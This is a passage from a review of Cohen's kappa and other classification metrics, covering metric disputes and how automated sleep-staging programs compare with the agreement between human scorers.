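Foody thinks κ can put the worse of two classifiers first, at least for satellite maps. Foody considers seven common arguments for κ and calls each either wrong or equally true of simpler measures. For example, Foody argues that map users don't need a correction for chance, because they need to know how many labels are wrong, and a label that is right by luck is still right. Foody also notes that users can set an accuracy target before the work starts, such as 95% overall and 95% for each class, but can't set a sensible target for κ without knowing the label totals.

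One of Foody's examples, a map, meets that target. It finds 40 of the 42 cases of the rare class and labels 911 of the 958 other cases correctly, yet its κ is just under 0.60. Foody takes this as evidence against κ, because a value in that range is called "moderate", which is a poor description of such an accurate map. But 47 of the 87 cases that the map assigns to the rare class are wrong, and a user who has to visit all 87 would want to know that. Per-class accuracy and κ are both correct, and the full table, which Foody recommends publishing, shows why they differ.

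Powers objects to κ because the class balance in use may differ from the balance in validation. In one of Powers's simulations, a program gives an informed answer to 15% of cases and guesses the rest, calling 20% of its guesses positive. Its κ is 0.15 if 20% of the cases are positive and 0.08 if 80% are. Powers recommends informedness, which is 0.15 in both settings. For two classes, informedness is Se + Sp − 1, the factor that measures separation in the prevalence formula. Powers concludes that "None of the symmetric Kappas designed for raters are suitable for classifiers," and would keep MCC for comparing two sets of labels with equal standing.

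Opitz arrives at nearly the same measure through prevalence calibration, which rescales the confusion matrix so that every class has the same number of cases. κ calculated from the rescaled matrix depends only on the average of the per-class sensitivities. For two classes it is identical to informedness, so A scores 0.80 and B scores 0.49 at every prevalence.

These scores don't change with the test set, but they still fix how many false alarms count as much as one miss. Informedness divides misses by the number of ill people and false alarms by the number of healthy people, so at 1% prevalence one miss counts as much as 99 false alarms. That weighting is a poor fit for a clinic that would accept only ten false alarms to avoid a miss. Informedness always ranks A first, even on the ward where the false alarms keep the nurses from their patients.

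The choice of metric can also change the ranking in real contests. Opitz reanalysed a 2017 competition in which 37 programs sorted tweets into positive, negative and neutral. The organizers ranked them by average per-class sensitivity, and two programs shared first place. Ranked by κ, one of the two stays first and the other drops to fourth, behind the programs that came third and fifth. The program in fifth place had the highest accuracy. The κ values of these four programs all lie between 0.465 and 0.473, so their order means little. Opitz suggests that organizers who can't make a strong case for one metric should report several and name more than one winner.

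A test of whether such a difference is real has to account for both programs labelling the same cases. Foody notes that the usual significance test for two κ values assumes independent samples. To compare accuracy on shared cases, Foody suggests the McNemar test, which uses only the cases that exactly one program labelled correctly.

*Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* tested how consistently different metrics rank programs. It trained five types of model on 156 versions of a Florida data set on reoffending, with prevalences from 8% to 83%. The variance in each model's rank was 0.11 to 0.42 under AUC, 0.59 to 1.25 under MCC and 0.66 to 1.34 under κ. AUC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. As with A and B, the better choice for a clinic can change with prevalence, so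 a metric that never changes its ranking will be wrong in some clinics. Powers adds that a larger AUC does not mean a program is better at the threshold someone uses.

The dependence on class balance also has a defender. Crow and Watts (2024), in *Limits to classification performance by relating Kullback-Leibler divergence to Cohen's Kappa*, call it inevitable and argue that κ describes performance correctly, especially when the program is meant to recognize both classes. They link κ to how far apart the two classes are in the data. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures, in bits, how much one probability distribution differs from another. It has a different value in each direction, D₁ and D₂, which they combine as 1/R = 1/D₁ + 1/D₂. Their formula for the best κ that any program can reach is

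κ ≈ 1 − 2^(−R)

The programs they tested came close to this value on four real data sets, including one on breast cancer and one on heart disease, and they take this as proof that no program could have done better. But the formula is only approximate. In their simplest simulated case, the two classes have bell-shaped distributions about one standard deviation apart. The formula gives a κ of 0.23, but a cutoff halfway between the two averages reaches 0.39 on balanced data.

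Crow and Watts also limit their own defence, saying that a single overall error rate makes sense only when the classes are reasonably balanced. In their simulations, this meant that each class had at least 20% of the cases. Their breast cancer data meet this condition, with 37% malignant cases, but screening does not, given the yearly rate they cite of 166 new breast cancers per 100,000 women in the UK. The prevalence at which A and B change places, 10.5%, is also below 20%.

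### Which measure answers which question

Most of these disagreements come from using one number for several clinical questions. The table shows the measures that answer them directly, with values for A and B at 1% prevalence:

| Question | Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many ill people will it find? | Sensitivity | 90% | 50% |
| How many healthy people will it leave alone? | Specificity | 90% | 99% |
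| If it flags this patient, how likely is the patient to be ill? | Positive predictive value | 8% | 34% |
| If it does not, how likely is the patient to be healthy? | Negative predictive value | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Which should this clinic use, if one miss is as bad as 10 false alarms? | Expected cost per 10,000 people, in false alarms | 1,090 | 599 |
| And if one miss is as bad as 50? | Expected cost, as above | 1,490 | 2,599 |

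The predictive values apply to a particular prevalence, but anyone who knows the sensitivity and specificity can recalculate them for a new clinic with similar patients. AUC is missing from the table because calculating it requires the programs' scores, not just their yes-or-no labels. It is the probability that a randomly chosen ill person gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so it is useful early in development, before anyone has chosen a threshold.

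Expected cost is the only one of these measures that determines which detector a clinic should use, and calculating it requires someone to state how bad a miss is. At 1% prevalence, the two detectors have the same expected cost if one miss is as bad as about 22 false alarms. A is better if a miss is worse than that, and B is better if it is less bad, so a clinic can often choose without agreeing on an exact ratio. κ is higher for B however bad a miss is.

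## How do machines' kappas compare with those of human experts?

When a sleep-staging program and several experts score the same nights, the program's κ with an expert is usually about as high as the κ between two experts, and often slightly higher. Comparing a program's κ with an expert κ from another study is much less reliable, because published expert values range from below 0.6 to above 0.9.

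### How well experts agree with one another

Papers on sleep software often quote a κ of 0.76 for human scorers. According to Choo and colleagues, it comes from Lee and colleagues' 2022 meta-analysis of 11 studies. *ZleepAnlystNet* (Jirakittayakorn, Wongsawat and Mitrirattanakul, 2024) lists the meta-analysis's values for the five sleep stages. The next table compares them with the Fleiss' kappas of the ten Sleep Revolution scorers, from Nikkonen and colleagues, and of the three raters in *Analysis of Interrater Reliability and Interpretive Discrepancies in Polysomnography Scoring* (2026).

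| | Meta-analysis, 11 studies | Sleep Revolution, 10 scorers | 2026 study, 3 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| All stages | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Wake | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| N1 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| N2 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| N3 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| REM | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

The overall κ of 0.76 in the meta-analysis column is higher than all five stage values. An overall κ is a weighted average of the stage values and cannot be higher than all of them, so the overall and stage figures must come from different studies or from different ways of weighting the studies. Together, they don't describe any typical pair of scorers.

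Jirakittayakorn and colleagues use these values as rough criteria for judging software. For N1, that sets a very low standard. A program with an N1 κ of 0.30 would score above the meta-analysis's value, below the Sleep Revolution scorers and far below the three raters of 2026.

Those three raters had unusually favourable conditions. They were two technologists and a physician, each with at least ten years of experience, who scored 30 patients from one Korean university hospital. Before scoring, they went through the manual and trained together. They shared an institutional background and took part in the same kind of regular quality checks. According to the article, 0.93 may be an idealized upper bound, and scorers from different clinics would probably agree less.

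The Sleep Revolution scorers came from seven centres. The three pairs who worked at the same centre had the three highest κ values, 0.78, 0.79 and 0.85. The lowest value, 0.58, was between two scorers who also agreed least with everyone else. Over the 50 nights, one of them marked 6,373 minutes of N3 and the other 2,659, so their κ for N3 could not have exceeded 0.51 even if the first had marked every N3 epoch that the second did. Nikkonen and colleagues suspect that some scorers measure the length of every slow wave in an epoch while others judge the epoch by its overall look.

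Agreement within a laboratory does not mean that its scorers are right, because colleagues who share an unusual reading of a rule will still agree with each other. Bakker, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Scoring sleep with artificial intelligence enables quantification of sleep stage ambiguity*, examined three groups of 6, 9 and 12 scorers, and in each group the highest κ was again between people from the same centre. In the group of 12, the closest pair had a κ of 0.78, but one of the two had a κ of only 0.64 with the majority of the group, lower than that of ten of the other scorers.

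Agreement between human scorers also depends on the patients. Among the three raters of 2026, κ was 0.86 for patients with severe sleep apnea and at least 0.93 for every other group. For one pair of raters, it was 0.79 on the severe cases. People with severe apnea wake briefly and repeatedly, so their nights contain more transitions between stages, which are hard to place. Nikkonen and colleagues also found lower agreement on nights with more breathing events and more stage changes. In earlier studies of Parkinson's disease, which alters the brain waves that scorers rely on, κ between humans was about 0.61.

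Adding raters does not in itself lower Fleiss' kappa, which is based on pairs of raters. But three raters make only three pairs, while ten make 45, so a kappa from a small panel depends more on who is on it. The Sleep Revolution project would have reported 0.85 if it had used only the two scorers who agreed most, and 0.58 if it had used only the two who agreed least.

The share of epochs on which everybody agrees does fall as a group grows. Bakker and colleagues found complete agreement on 46% of epochs with 6 scorers, 38% with 9 and 32% with 12. A simple formula fitted their results almost perfectly:

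share of epochs with complete agreement = 98% × n^(−0.44)

Here n is the number of scorers. The formula predicts complete agreement on about 72% of epochs for two scorers, 36% for ten and 24% for 24. The ten Sleep Revolution scorers agreed completely on 48%, so the formula does not fit other scorers and patients exactly. Still, for most epochs in a typical night, some competent scorer would choose a different label.

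### Program and expert, one against one

The simplest fair comparison uses three sets of labels for the same nights, two from humans and one from the program. Choo and colleagues did this with the 86 patients in Singapore. The κ between the hospital's technologists and an outside technologist was 0.702. The program's κ was 0.726 with the hospital's technologists and 0.713 with the outside one. Averaged over patients, the three values were 0.673, 0.695 and 0.680, which did not differ significantly (p = 0.20). Some of the researchers worked for Neurobit, which makes the program.

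The program was not ahead on every sleep stage. On REM, its κ with the two experts was 0.78 and 0.80, while the experts' κ with each other was 0.82. On N3 (deep sleep), its κ was 0.79 with the hospital's technologists but only 0.60 with the outside technologist, whose κ with the hospital's technologists was 0.63. The program therefore scored deep sleep much as the hospital's technologists did.

Automated sleep staging is harder to do well in patients with Parkinson's disease and in people with isolated REM sleep behaviour disorder, who act out their dreams and often develop Parkinson's or a related disease years later. *Fully-automated sleep staging* describes how researchers adapted U-Sleep, a neural network for this task, to these patients. They trained it on some 19,000 public recordings of other people, then trained it further on 339 nights from research centres in Denmark and Germany.

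The program's mean κ with the human scorer was 0.82 on test nights from the public collections. On nights from patients with Parkinson's or REM sleep behavior disorder, it was 0.66 before the extra training and 0.74 after. None of these test nights were used in training. At a Danish clinic that contributed no training data, the mean was 0.64. The median there was 0.75 for patients with neither disorder and between 0.59 and 0.65 for the groups with Parkinson's or REM sleep behavior disorder.

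These values could be low because the program scored badly or because the nights were hard to score. To find out, the researchers had a new scorer label 31 of the research nights without seeing the program's labels or the first scorer's. They chose 21 nights on which the κ between the program and the first scorer was below 0.6, and ten on which it was above 0.6.

| Nights | Program and first scorer | First and second scorer | Program and second scorer |
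|---|---|---|---|
| All 31 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| 21 nights below 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| 10 nights above 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

On the 21 nights with low agreement, the two humans agreed with each other slightly less than with the program, with a κ of 0.49. If the program had been at fault, they should have agreed much better than that. The first scorer agreed better with the human colleague than with the program on only 8 of the 31 nights.

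The way the researchers chose the nights distorts the first column. Nights fell into the low or high group partly because the first scorer and the program happened to agree less or more than usual. Those chance differences don't carry over to a new scorer, so the second scorer's κ with the program is less extreme in both groups. The program was also trained partly on the first scorer's labels, which may have raised their agreement on the nights in the high group. The researchers say the 31 nights cannot be used to estimate human agreement for the whole data set.

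Programs do much better on epochs that humans agree on. When the researchers kept only the epochs on which both scorers had chosen the same stage, the program's κ was 0.69 on the low nights and 0.84 on the high ones. Choo and colleagues got 0.85 after dropping the 22% of epochs on which their two human sources differed. The remaining epochs are the easy ones, so these values are little evidence of how well a program scores the rest.

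### Program against the majority

Bakker and colleagues tested one program, Somnolyzer, in several comparisons. Philips makes Somnolyzer, and six of the nine authors worked there. The developers had trained it on 588 nights labelled by 30 experts from eight laboratories. The test used 95 other nights from three earlier studies: 70 nights from middle-aged women with 6 scorers, 15 nights from one clinic with 9 scorers, and 10 nights from three clinics with 12 scorers.

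They calculated three kinds of κ for each of the three groups of nights. The first compared each scorer with every other scorer. The second compared each scorer with the majority of the other scorers. They tested the program against the same majorities and averaged the results, so that neither the program nor the scorers had an easier reference. The third counted a label as correct if at least one other scorer had chosen it.

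| Nights and scorers | Compared with | Human scorers | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 nights, 6 scorers | One other scorer | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| | Majority of the others | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| | Any of the others | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 15 nights, 9 scorers | One other scorer | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| | Majority of the others | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| | Any of the others | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 10 nights, 12 scorers | One other scorer | 0.60 | 0.64 |
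| | Majority of the others | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| | Any of the others | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The program's κ is higher than the humans' in every row, and the gap is widest against the majority. A majority vote removes much of the effect of one scorer's quirks, so a typical scorer, human or program, agrees with it better than with a single person. When the reference changed from one scorer to the majority, the program's κ rose by 0.09 to 0.12 and the humans' by 0.07 to 0.09.

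Bakker and colleagues justify the "any scorer" comparison by arguing that every expert's reading is acceptable. The test is very lenient because, with 11 colleagues to choose from, almost any plausible label will match at least one of theirs. The human experts' values rise from 0.90 to 0.96 as the groups get larger, although the experts agree no better with one another.

The paper contradicts itself on how often the program beat all the human scorers. According to the results section, the program had a higher κ with the majority than every scorer on 54 of the 95 nights, or 57%. The discussion section gives 47%, but the count of nights supports 57%. The program beat at least three of the human scorers on every night.

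Groups of human scorers again differed on N3. In the group of 70 nights, the program found 92% of the epochs that the majority called N3, but the majority agreed with only 60% of the program's N3 labels. In the group of 10 nights, the figures were 66% and 92%. The program was the same both times, so Bakker and colleagues attribute most of the reversal to the human scorers, who apparently required more slow-wave activity for N3 in one group than in the other.

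### An ensemble of programs against a panel of humans

If a majority of humans scores better than one human, a majority of programs might score better than one program. Dei Rossi and colleagues tested this with SOMNUS, which averages the stage probabilities from three types of neural network. They trained each type on brain waves alone, on eye movements alone and on both. The test nights came from 25 healthy people and 55 patients with sleep apnea, and five experts had scored each night. None of the networks had seen these nights in training. The next table gives each scorer's mean κ with the majority of the experts:

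| | Healthy, 25 nights | Sleep apnea, 55 nights |
|---|---|---|
| SOMNUS | 0.889 | 0.854 |
| SimpleSleepNet, a program developed on these data sets | 0.846 | 0.823 |
| Best expert | 0.830 | 0.805 |
| Average of the five experts | 0.799 | 0.765 |
| Lowest expert | 0.733 | 0.749 |

SOMNUS had the highest κ in both groups, ahead even of a program whose developers had used these same data sets. Its κ with individual experts was less striking, between 0.75 and 0.82 for the healthy sleepers and between 0.73 and 0.80 for the patients. Its advantage over the best expert was clear for overall κ, but it was not statistically significant for N1, N3 or REM in the healthy group, or for wake or N3 in the apnea group.

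The comparison is also slightly uneven. Dei Rossi and colleagues judged each expert against the other four, but they judged SOMNUS against the four most reliable experts. The least reliable expert therefore voted on the reference for each of the other experts but not on the one for SOMNUS, which may account for part of the gap. Bakker and colleagues avoided the problem by judging the experts and the machine against the same majorities.

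The programs also agreed with one another more than the experts did. Dei Rossi and colleagues measured this with a score that gives a label more credit when more of the other scorers chose it. On the healthy nights, the score was 0.944 among the programs and 0.894 among the experts. On the apnea nights, it was 0.902 and 0.885. This is to be expected, since the programs had all learned from the same recordings.

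Epochs on which the programs disagreed or were unsure tended to be epochs on which the experts disagreed. A simple model using both signals predicted disagreement among the experts with an AUC of 0.82 for the healthy sleepers and 0.83 for the patients. Bakker and colleagues found that the probabilities that one program, Somnolyzer, gave each stage closely matched the share of scorers who chose it, with an intraclass correlation of 0.91. A κ that compares only one label per epoch from each scorer leaves this information out.

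### Program, technicians and crowd against a fixed panel

Tripathi and colleagues used a reference that none of the tested scorers had a hand in, the labels of the AASM panel, whose five experts had helped to write the scoring rules. The limb-movement test was only one part of their study. On the same 57 recordings, with 200 selected epochs each, they also compared CAISR, the three technicians (all from one university laboratory) and the crowd with the panel on three other tasks. The κ values were:

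| Task | CAISR | Technicians, lowest to highest | Technicians, mean | Crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep staging | 0.70 | 0.57 to 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Arousals | 0.45 | 0.43 to 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| Breathing events | 0.34 | 0.31 to 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.78 |

The article calls the technicians' averages "inter-technician agreement", but they are averages of each technician's κ with the panel. The article gives only one κ between two technicians, which is 0.70 for staging, from the pair that agreed best. CAISR's κ with the technicians ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 on that task.

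Tripathi and colleagues conclude that CAISR performs as well as an experienced technician. This holds for staging, where one technician scored well above CAISR, one about the same and one well below. For arousals and breathing events, CAISR scored within the technicians' range but below their mean, and for limb movements its κ of 0.11 was just below the lowest technician's 0.12.

The staging κ values also depend on the mix of sleep stages in the test set. CAISR agreed with the panel on 82% of epochs, and pairs of Sleep Revolution scorers agreed on 79%, yet the Sleep Revolution κ is slightly higher. This is because 61% of the AASM epochs were N2, which raised chance agreement to about 0.40, compared with 0.27 in the Sleep Revolution recordings. With chance agreement of 0.27, CAISR's 82% would have given a κ of 0.75.

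For arousals, the published figures are enough to rebuild the two-by-two tables in the same way as for limb movements. The panel marked 952 of the 11,400 epochs. The numbers below are approximate because the published κ values are rounded:

| | Epochs marked | Share of the panel's arousal epochs found | Share of marks that the panel shared | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISR | 1,890 | 76% | 38% | 0.45 |
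| Technician 1 | 1,810 | 86% | 45% | 0.54 |
| Technician 2 | 1,000 | 56% | 53% | 0.50 |
| Technician 3 | 1,230 | 55% | 43% | 0.43 |
| Crowd | 890 | 82% | 87% | 0.83 |

CAISR and technician 3 have nearly the same κ but make different mistakes. The program marked twice as many epochs as the panel and found three quarters of the arousals, while the technician marked far fewer and missed almost half. Technician 1 marked about as many epochs as CAISR but missed fewer arousals and made fewer false marks.

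Everyone except the crowd had trouble with breathing events. CAISR agreed with the panel on 83% of epochs, compared with 87% to 90% for the technicians. A program that marked no events would have agreed on 89%. Tripathi and colleagues point out that the types of apnea are difficult to tell apart and that the rules for shallow breathing changed while the recordings were being collected. Humans also disagreed about these events in Pitkänen and colleagues' study, where ten scorers marked events second by second and the κ between pairs of them ranged from 0.02 to 0.54.

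The crowd did better than any single person on every task. Much of this comes from voting, since the errors of thousands of people largely cancel out. But users of a training programme also practise on the panel's answers, so many have probably learned to score as the panel does. Tripathi and colleagues had only the crowd's most frequent answers, so they could not measure how well a typical user did.

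### Where the studies agree and where they differ

The five studies' results for sleep staging can be compared if the table shows which reference each kappa was measured against. In each row, the humans and the program scored the same nights.

| Study | Reference | Program's κ | Humans' κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choo and colleagues | One expert | 0.71 and 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Bakker and colleagues | One expert | 0.64 to 0.69 | 0.60 to 0.62 |
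| *Fully-automated sleep staging*, 31 nights | One expert | 0.58 and 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Bakker and colleagues | Majority of the other scorers | 0.75 to 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Dei Rossi and colleagues | Majority of four experts | 0.85 and 0.89 | 0.77 and 0.80 on average |
| Tripathi and colleagues | Panel of five experts | 0.70 | 0.57 to 0.80 |

In every row the program's κ is at least as high as the average human's. Against a single expert its lead is small, between 0.01 and 0.07. Programs and humans both have trouble with stage N1. Somnolyzer's κ with single scorers on N1 was 0.39 to 0.41, and the humans' was 0.32 or 0.33. In Singapore the program's values were 0.43 and 0.44, and the humans' was 0.40.

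The studies differ on whether a program beats the best human. Somnolyzer and SOMNUS did so on average in every group of nights, but CAISR was 0.10 behind the best of the three technicians. Dei Rossi and colleagues think SOMNUS agrees closely with the majority because it learned from very many recordings scored by people with different habits. That can't be the whole explanation, because CAISR also learned from recordings of more than 20,000 people from four sources. The reference may matter more. The majorities in the Somnolyzer and SOMNUS studies came from working scorers, whereas the AASM panel consisted of people who had helped to write the rules and may not interpret them as most scorers do.

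Researchers also disagree about what it would mean to beat humans. Bakker and colleagues and Dei Rossi and colleagues present it as a success. The researchers who adapted U-Sleep write that if a program scored clearly above human agreement, they would suspect overfitting, meaning that it had learned the quirks of its training labels. Their worry applies mainly to programs tested against the same scorers who labeled their training data, and much less to SOMNUS, which had never seen labels from the five experts.

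A program's κ also depends on whether its test nights come from the same source as its training nights. Bakker and colleagues collected published results for neural networks and found a mean κ of 0.80 in 14 studies that tested on nights from the same source and 0.70 in 13 that tested on nights from a different one. In the second group, κ ranged from 0.60 for patients with Parkinson's disease to 0.80 for healthy people. That gap is larger than any difference between program and humans in the table.

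None of the five studies is an independent test, because in each one at least some authors had built, adapted or sold the program. In 2022, Bakker and colleagues recommended comparing competing programs on one large set of recordings with many scorers, and suggested using the AASM's. Tripathi and colleagues have since used the AASM recordings, but they tested only their own program.

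## Does a kappa equal to the experts' show that the machine is as good as they are?

A κ equal to the experts' does not by itself show that a machine is as good as they are. It means that the machine's labels match an expert's about as well as another expert's would. To conclude that the machine is equally skilled, a reader must also assume that its errors are unrelated to those of the experts in the comparison, and no more harmful. Both assumptions often fail for programs that learned from human labels.

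The parity argument has four steps:

1. Trained experts are the best standard available.
2. They agree with one another at some κ.
3. The machine agrees with them at that κ or higher.
4. So the machine is as good as an expert.

### Experts who err independently

The argument works in the simplest case. Suppose half the people in a test are ill and each expert mislabels a random 10% of cases, independently of the other experts. Two such experts agree on 82% of cases and have a κ of 0.64, like the two independent raters considered earlier.

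If two sources err independently on shares a and b of the cases, and equally often on ill and healthy people, then in this balanced test

κ = (1 − 2a)(1 − 2b)

A machine that errs on 10% of cases therefore also has a κ of 0.64 with an expert. κ rises with the machine's skill, so a κ equal to the experts' does mean equal skill here. The formula also applies to a panel, and the majority of five such experts is wrong on only 0.9% of cases.

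| Labels | Compared with | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | Another expert | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Machine, wrong on 10% | One expert | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Perfect machine | One expert | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| One expert | Majority of five others | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Machine, wrong on 17% | Majority of five experts | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Perfect machine | Majority of five experts | 0.99 | 0.98 |

### Is agreement between experts a ceiling?

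In the model, a perfect machine reaches a κ of 0.80 against one expert, while two experts reach only 0.64 against each other, because both experts' errors lower the κ between them and only one expert's errors lower the machine's. Choo and colleagues write that the agreement between experts "provides an upper bound" for the performance of an automatic scorer, but the upper bound in this model is the square root of the experts' κ. For the two human sources in Singapore, with a κ of 0.70, it would be 0.84, so a program that matches their κ could still have much to gain. Choo and colleagues' own program exceeded the bound they proposed, though not significantly.

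The claim is common in language processing too. In *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, Boguslav and Cohen (not the Cohen who invented kappa) quote six papers that assert it. None of the papers that asserted it cited a source that establishes it, and neither Boguslav and Cohen nor a professional search service found one. They found 20 systems, in six papers, that scored higher than the human annotators' agreement. Some of those comparisons are loose because they compare a system's F1 score with a human agreement figure, and F1 equals κ only when chance agreement is close to zero.

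Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, avoided that problem by using the same measure for both. They simulated two annotators whose probability of labelling a case "yes" rises with a single measurement. Each annotator labelled 500 training cases, a simple program was trained on all 1,000 labels, and all three then labelled 100 new cases. Over 100 runs, the average κ was 0.16 between the annotators and about 0.35 between the program and an annotator. The program's κ was higher because it always chose the likelier label, while the annotators sometimes chose the less likely one.

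They then varied how random the annotators were, how far their thresholds differed, whether the program had all the information that the annotators used, and whether its own labels were random. The program came out ahead in 46 of the 54 combinations. In all eight exceptions it lacked some of the annotators' information. Richie and colleagues suspect that this explains why people came to believe in a ceiling, because for decades most programs lacked much of the information that humans could use. Agreement between annotators also predicts how well a program will do, and it is easy to mistake that relationship for a limit.

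A program can also exceed the experts' κ by setting its threshold between theirs. Suppose that expert A labels as N3 the 20% of epochs with the most slow-wave activity, expert B labels only the top 10%, and a program labels the top 15%. κ is 0.62 between the experts, 0.83 between the program and A, and 0.77 between the program and B. If B's threshold is the one the scoring manual intends, B is right on every epoch and the program is wrong on 5% of them, even though the program agrees better with each expert than the experts agree with each other. Richie and colleagues found the same effect in their simulations, where the program's lead grew as the annotators' thresholds moved apart.

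*Explainable Agreement through Simulation* (2018) argues that if a classifier does better than a reasonable model of a human annotator, researchers cannot conclude that it is better, because it may have learned noise in the data set. Like the U-Sleep researchers' worry about overfitting, this applies mainly when the same people labeled the training and test data.

### Which human kappa?

The comparison is fair only if the machine and the experts are scored against the same reference. In the model, an expert has a κ of 0.64 with another expert and 0.79 with the majority of five others. If a paper reported a machine's κ with a consensus beside the κ between pairs of experts, a machine exactly as good as an expert would appear to lead by 0.15. A machine that is wrong on 17% of cases, nearly twice as many as an expert, would appear to match the experts.

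The same thing would happen with real data. On the 70 nights with six scorers that Bakker and colleagues used, Somnolyzer's κ with the majority was 0.78, and the humans' κ with one another was 0.62. Comparing these two values would give the program a lead of 0.16, about twice its lead when both are measured against the same reference.

Choo and colleagues made this kind of comparison for the clinical measures that they derived from the labels. They used the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sources give every patient the same value. For the share of sleep spent in REM, the program scored 0.83 against the average of the two human sources, while the humans scored 0.78 against each other. But an average of two people is a steadier reference than one person. Against each human source separately, the program scored 0.70 and 0.87, which average 0.78, the same as the humans' score.

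Which experts the machine is compared with matters as much. *Repeated automatic sleep scoring based on ear-EEG is a valuable alternative* tested programs that stage sleep from electrodes worn in the ear. Their κ with two human scorers was between 0.70 and 0.74, which is about equal to the Singapore experts' 0.70. But the two scorers in the ear study, who worked from full recordings, had a κ of 0.83 with each other. The ear programs were well below that, while a program that used the full recordings came close, at 0.81.

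### When the machine shares the experts' errors

If a machine's errors are not independent of an expert's, κ can be high for reasons unrelated to accuracy. A machine that gives the same answer as one expert on every case has a κ of 1 with that expert but is still wrong on 10% of cases. Its κ with any other expert is 0.64.

Scorers from the same laboratory can also share errors. Suppose that all of a laboratory's scorers misread one rule and so mislabel the same 5% of cases, and that individual slips bring each scorer's total error rate to 10%. Two of these scorers have a κ of 0.81 with each other but only 0.64 with an outside expert. If a program has learned the misreading from the laboratory's labels, it can be wrong on 19.5% of all cases and still have a κ of 0.64 with the laboratory's scorers. Its κ with an outside expert would be 0.49, but a study that used only the laboratory's own scorers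 would not show this.

Bakker and colleagues suspect that real laboratories have such habits, because the scorers who agreed most closely with each other came from the same centre but did not always agree well with the majority.

Programs learn these habits in training. According to *Automatic Sleep Staging of EEG Signals* (2021), a program trained on one scorer's labels scores much as that scorer does, and will disagree with a new scorer about as much as two humans disagree. *RobustSleepNet* (2021) measured the effect on two sets of nights that five experts had each scored. Training on the experts' consensus instead of one expert's labels raised the average F1 score by 4% with one set and 2.5% with the other. The program's measured performance also changed with the choice of scorer for the test nights.

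Researchers have tried two ways to keep one scorer's habits out of the labels. *Multi-Scored Sleep Databases* (2022) trained programs on the spread of the scorers' choices for each epoch, not just the majority's choice. Hoseini, Baseri and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Scorer Modeling*, object that a program that reproduces its reference perfectly may only have reproduced one scorer's opinion. They trained a separate classifier to imitate each of the five experts, used its mistakes to estimate how far to trust that expert's label for each stage, and weighted the five labels accordingly when combining them.

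On the healthy sleepers' nights, a classifier reached 86.1% accuracy with the new labels, against 85.0% with the usual consensus and 83.6% with the best single scorer's labels. This is weak evidence that the new labels are closer to the truth. The weights came from classifiers that used the same features of the recordings, so the method favours labels that such a classifier can predict. For N1, the stage experts find hardest, the classifier's F1 score was lower with the new labels (0.32) than with the usual consensus (0.34).

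Experts who check a program's output can also adopt its errors. *Validation of the Somnolyzer 24×7 automatic scoring system in children* lists an early study of that program in which two experts who scored independently had a κ of 0.68. When the experts instead produced their labels by checking the program's output, the κ between them was 0.991, because they had left nearly all of the output unchanged. Alvarez-Estevez and Rijsman (2022), in *Computer-assisted analysis of polysomnographic recordings improves inter-scorer associated agreement and scoring times*, also found that 12 experts agreed better when they worked with computer assistance. Agreement between experts who start from a program's output is a poor benchmark for that program.

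Experts who change the program's labels tend to move them towards their own habits. Technologists at the Singapore hospital changed the program's labels for 11.6% of epochs on review. This raised the labels' agreement with the technologists' own earlier scoring from 79.6% to 82.2%, but lowered agreement with the outside technologist from 79.6% to 78.4%.

### Cases that are hard for everyone

Experts also err on the same hard cases. Suppose they are always right on 80% of cases and each toss a coin on the other 20%. Each is still wrong on 10% of cases, but any two now agree on 90%, so their κ is 0.80. A perfect machine also has a κ of 0.80 with an expert, but so does a machine that tosses a coin on the hard cases, and so does one that gets them all wrong, because the expert's toss matches any label half the time. Comparing the machine with the majority vote of five experts does not help, because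 on the hard cases that vote is also a coin toss.

Sleep staging resembles this model more than the one with independent slips. Bakker and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Younes and colleagues in which two experienced technologists produced six scorings of 56 nights: two from scratch, two by editing their own earlier scoring and two by editing a program's. All six matched on 66% of epochs, and 82% of the remaining epochs were equivocal, meaning they could reasonably take more than one label. The equivocal share ranged from 3% to 76% across recordings. If an epoch has no correct label, a program cannot be right or wrong about it, and κ for those epochs measures only shared preferences.

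*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) shows how to bound experts' accuracy from their agreement when the true labels are unknown. If two experts are each right on a share s of cases, and one being right never makes the other less likely to be right, they agree on at least s² of cases. The average expert's accuracy is therefore at most the square root of the rate at which pairs of experts agree. If two experts assign one of two labels and each errs independently on 10% of cases, they agree on 82% of cases. The limit is then √0.82 = 0.906, just above their true accuracy of 0.90.

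They show that the machine's accuracy is at least its rate of agreement with the experts' combined label, provided that when the combined label is wrong, the machine is at least as likely to give the right answer as to repeat the mistake. If this minimum is higher than the maximum for the experts' average accuracy, the machine is more accurate than the average expert.

SOMNUS, the ensemble of Dei Rossi and colleagues, comes close to passing this test. Hoseini and colleagues counted how many of the five experts chose the same stage for each epoch of the healthy sleepers' nights. Their counts imply that the average pair of experts agreed on 78% or 79% of epochs, which limits the average expert's accuracy to about 0.89. SOMNUS's accuracy against the consensus was 0.91, which is above that limit but about equal to a stricter one that allows for the small number of experts.

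It also depends on the condition about repeated mistakes. SOMNUS learned from human labels on tens of thousands of nights, so it may well repeat mistakes that human scorers commonly make. Xu and colleagues found that both conditions held when people counted coloured shapes in images, where the answers were known. They advise others to check the conditions on a small set of true labels, but sleep staging has no true labels.

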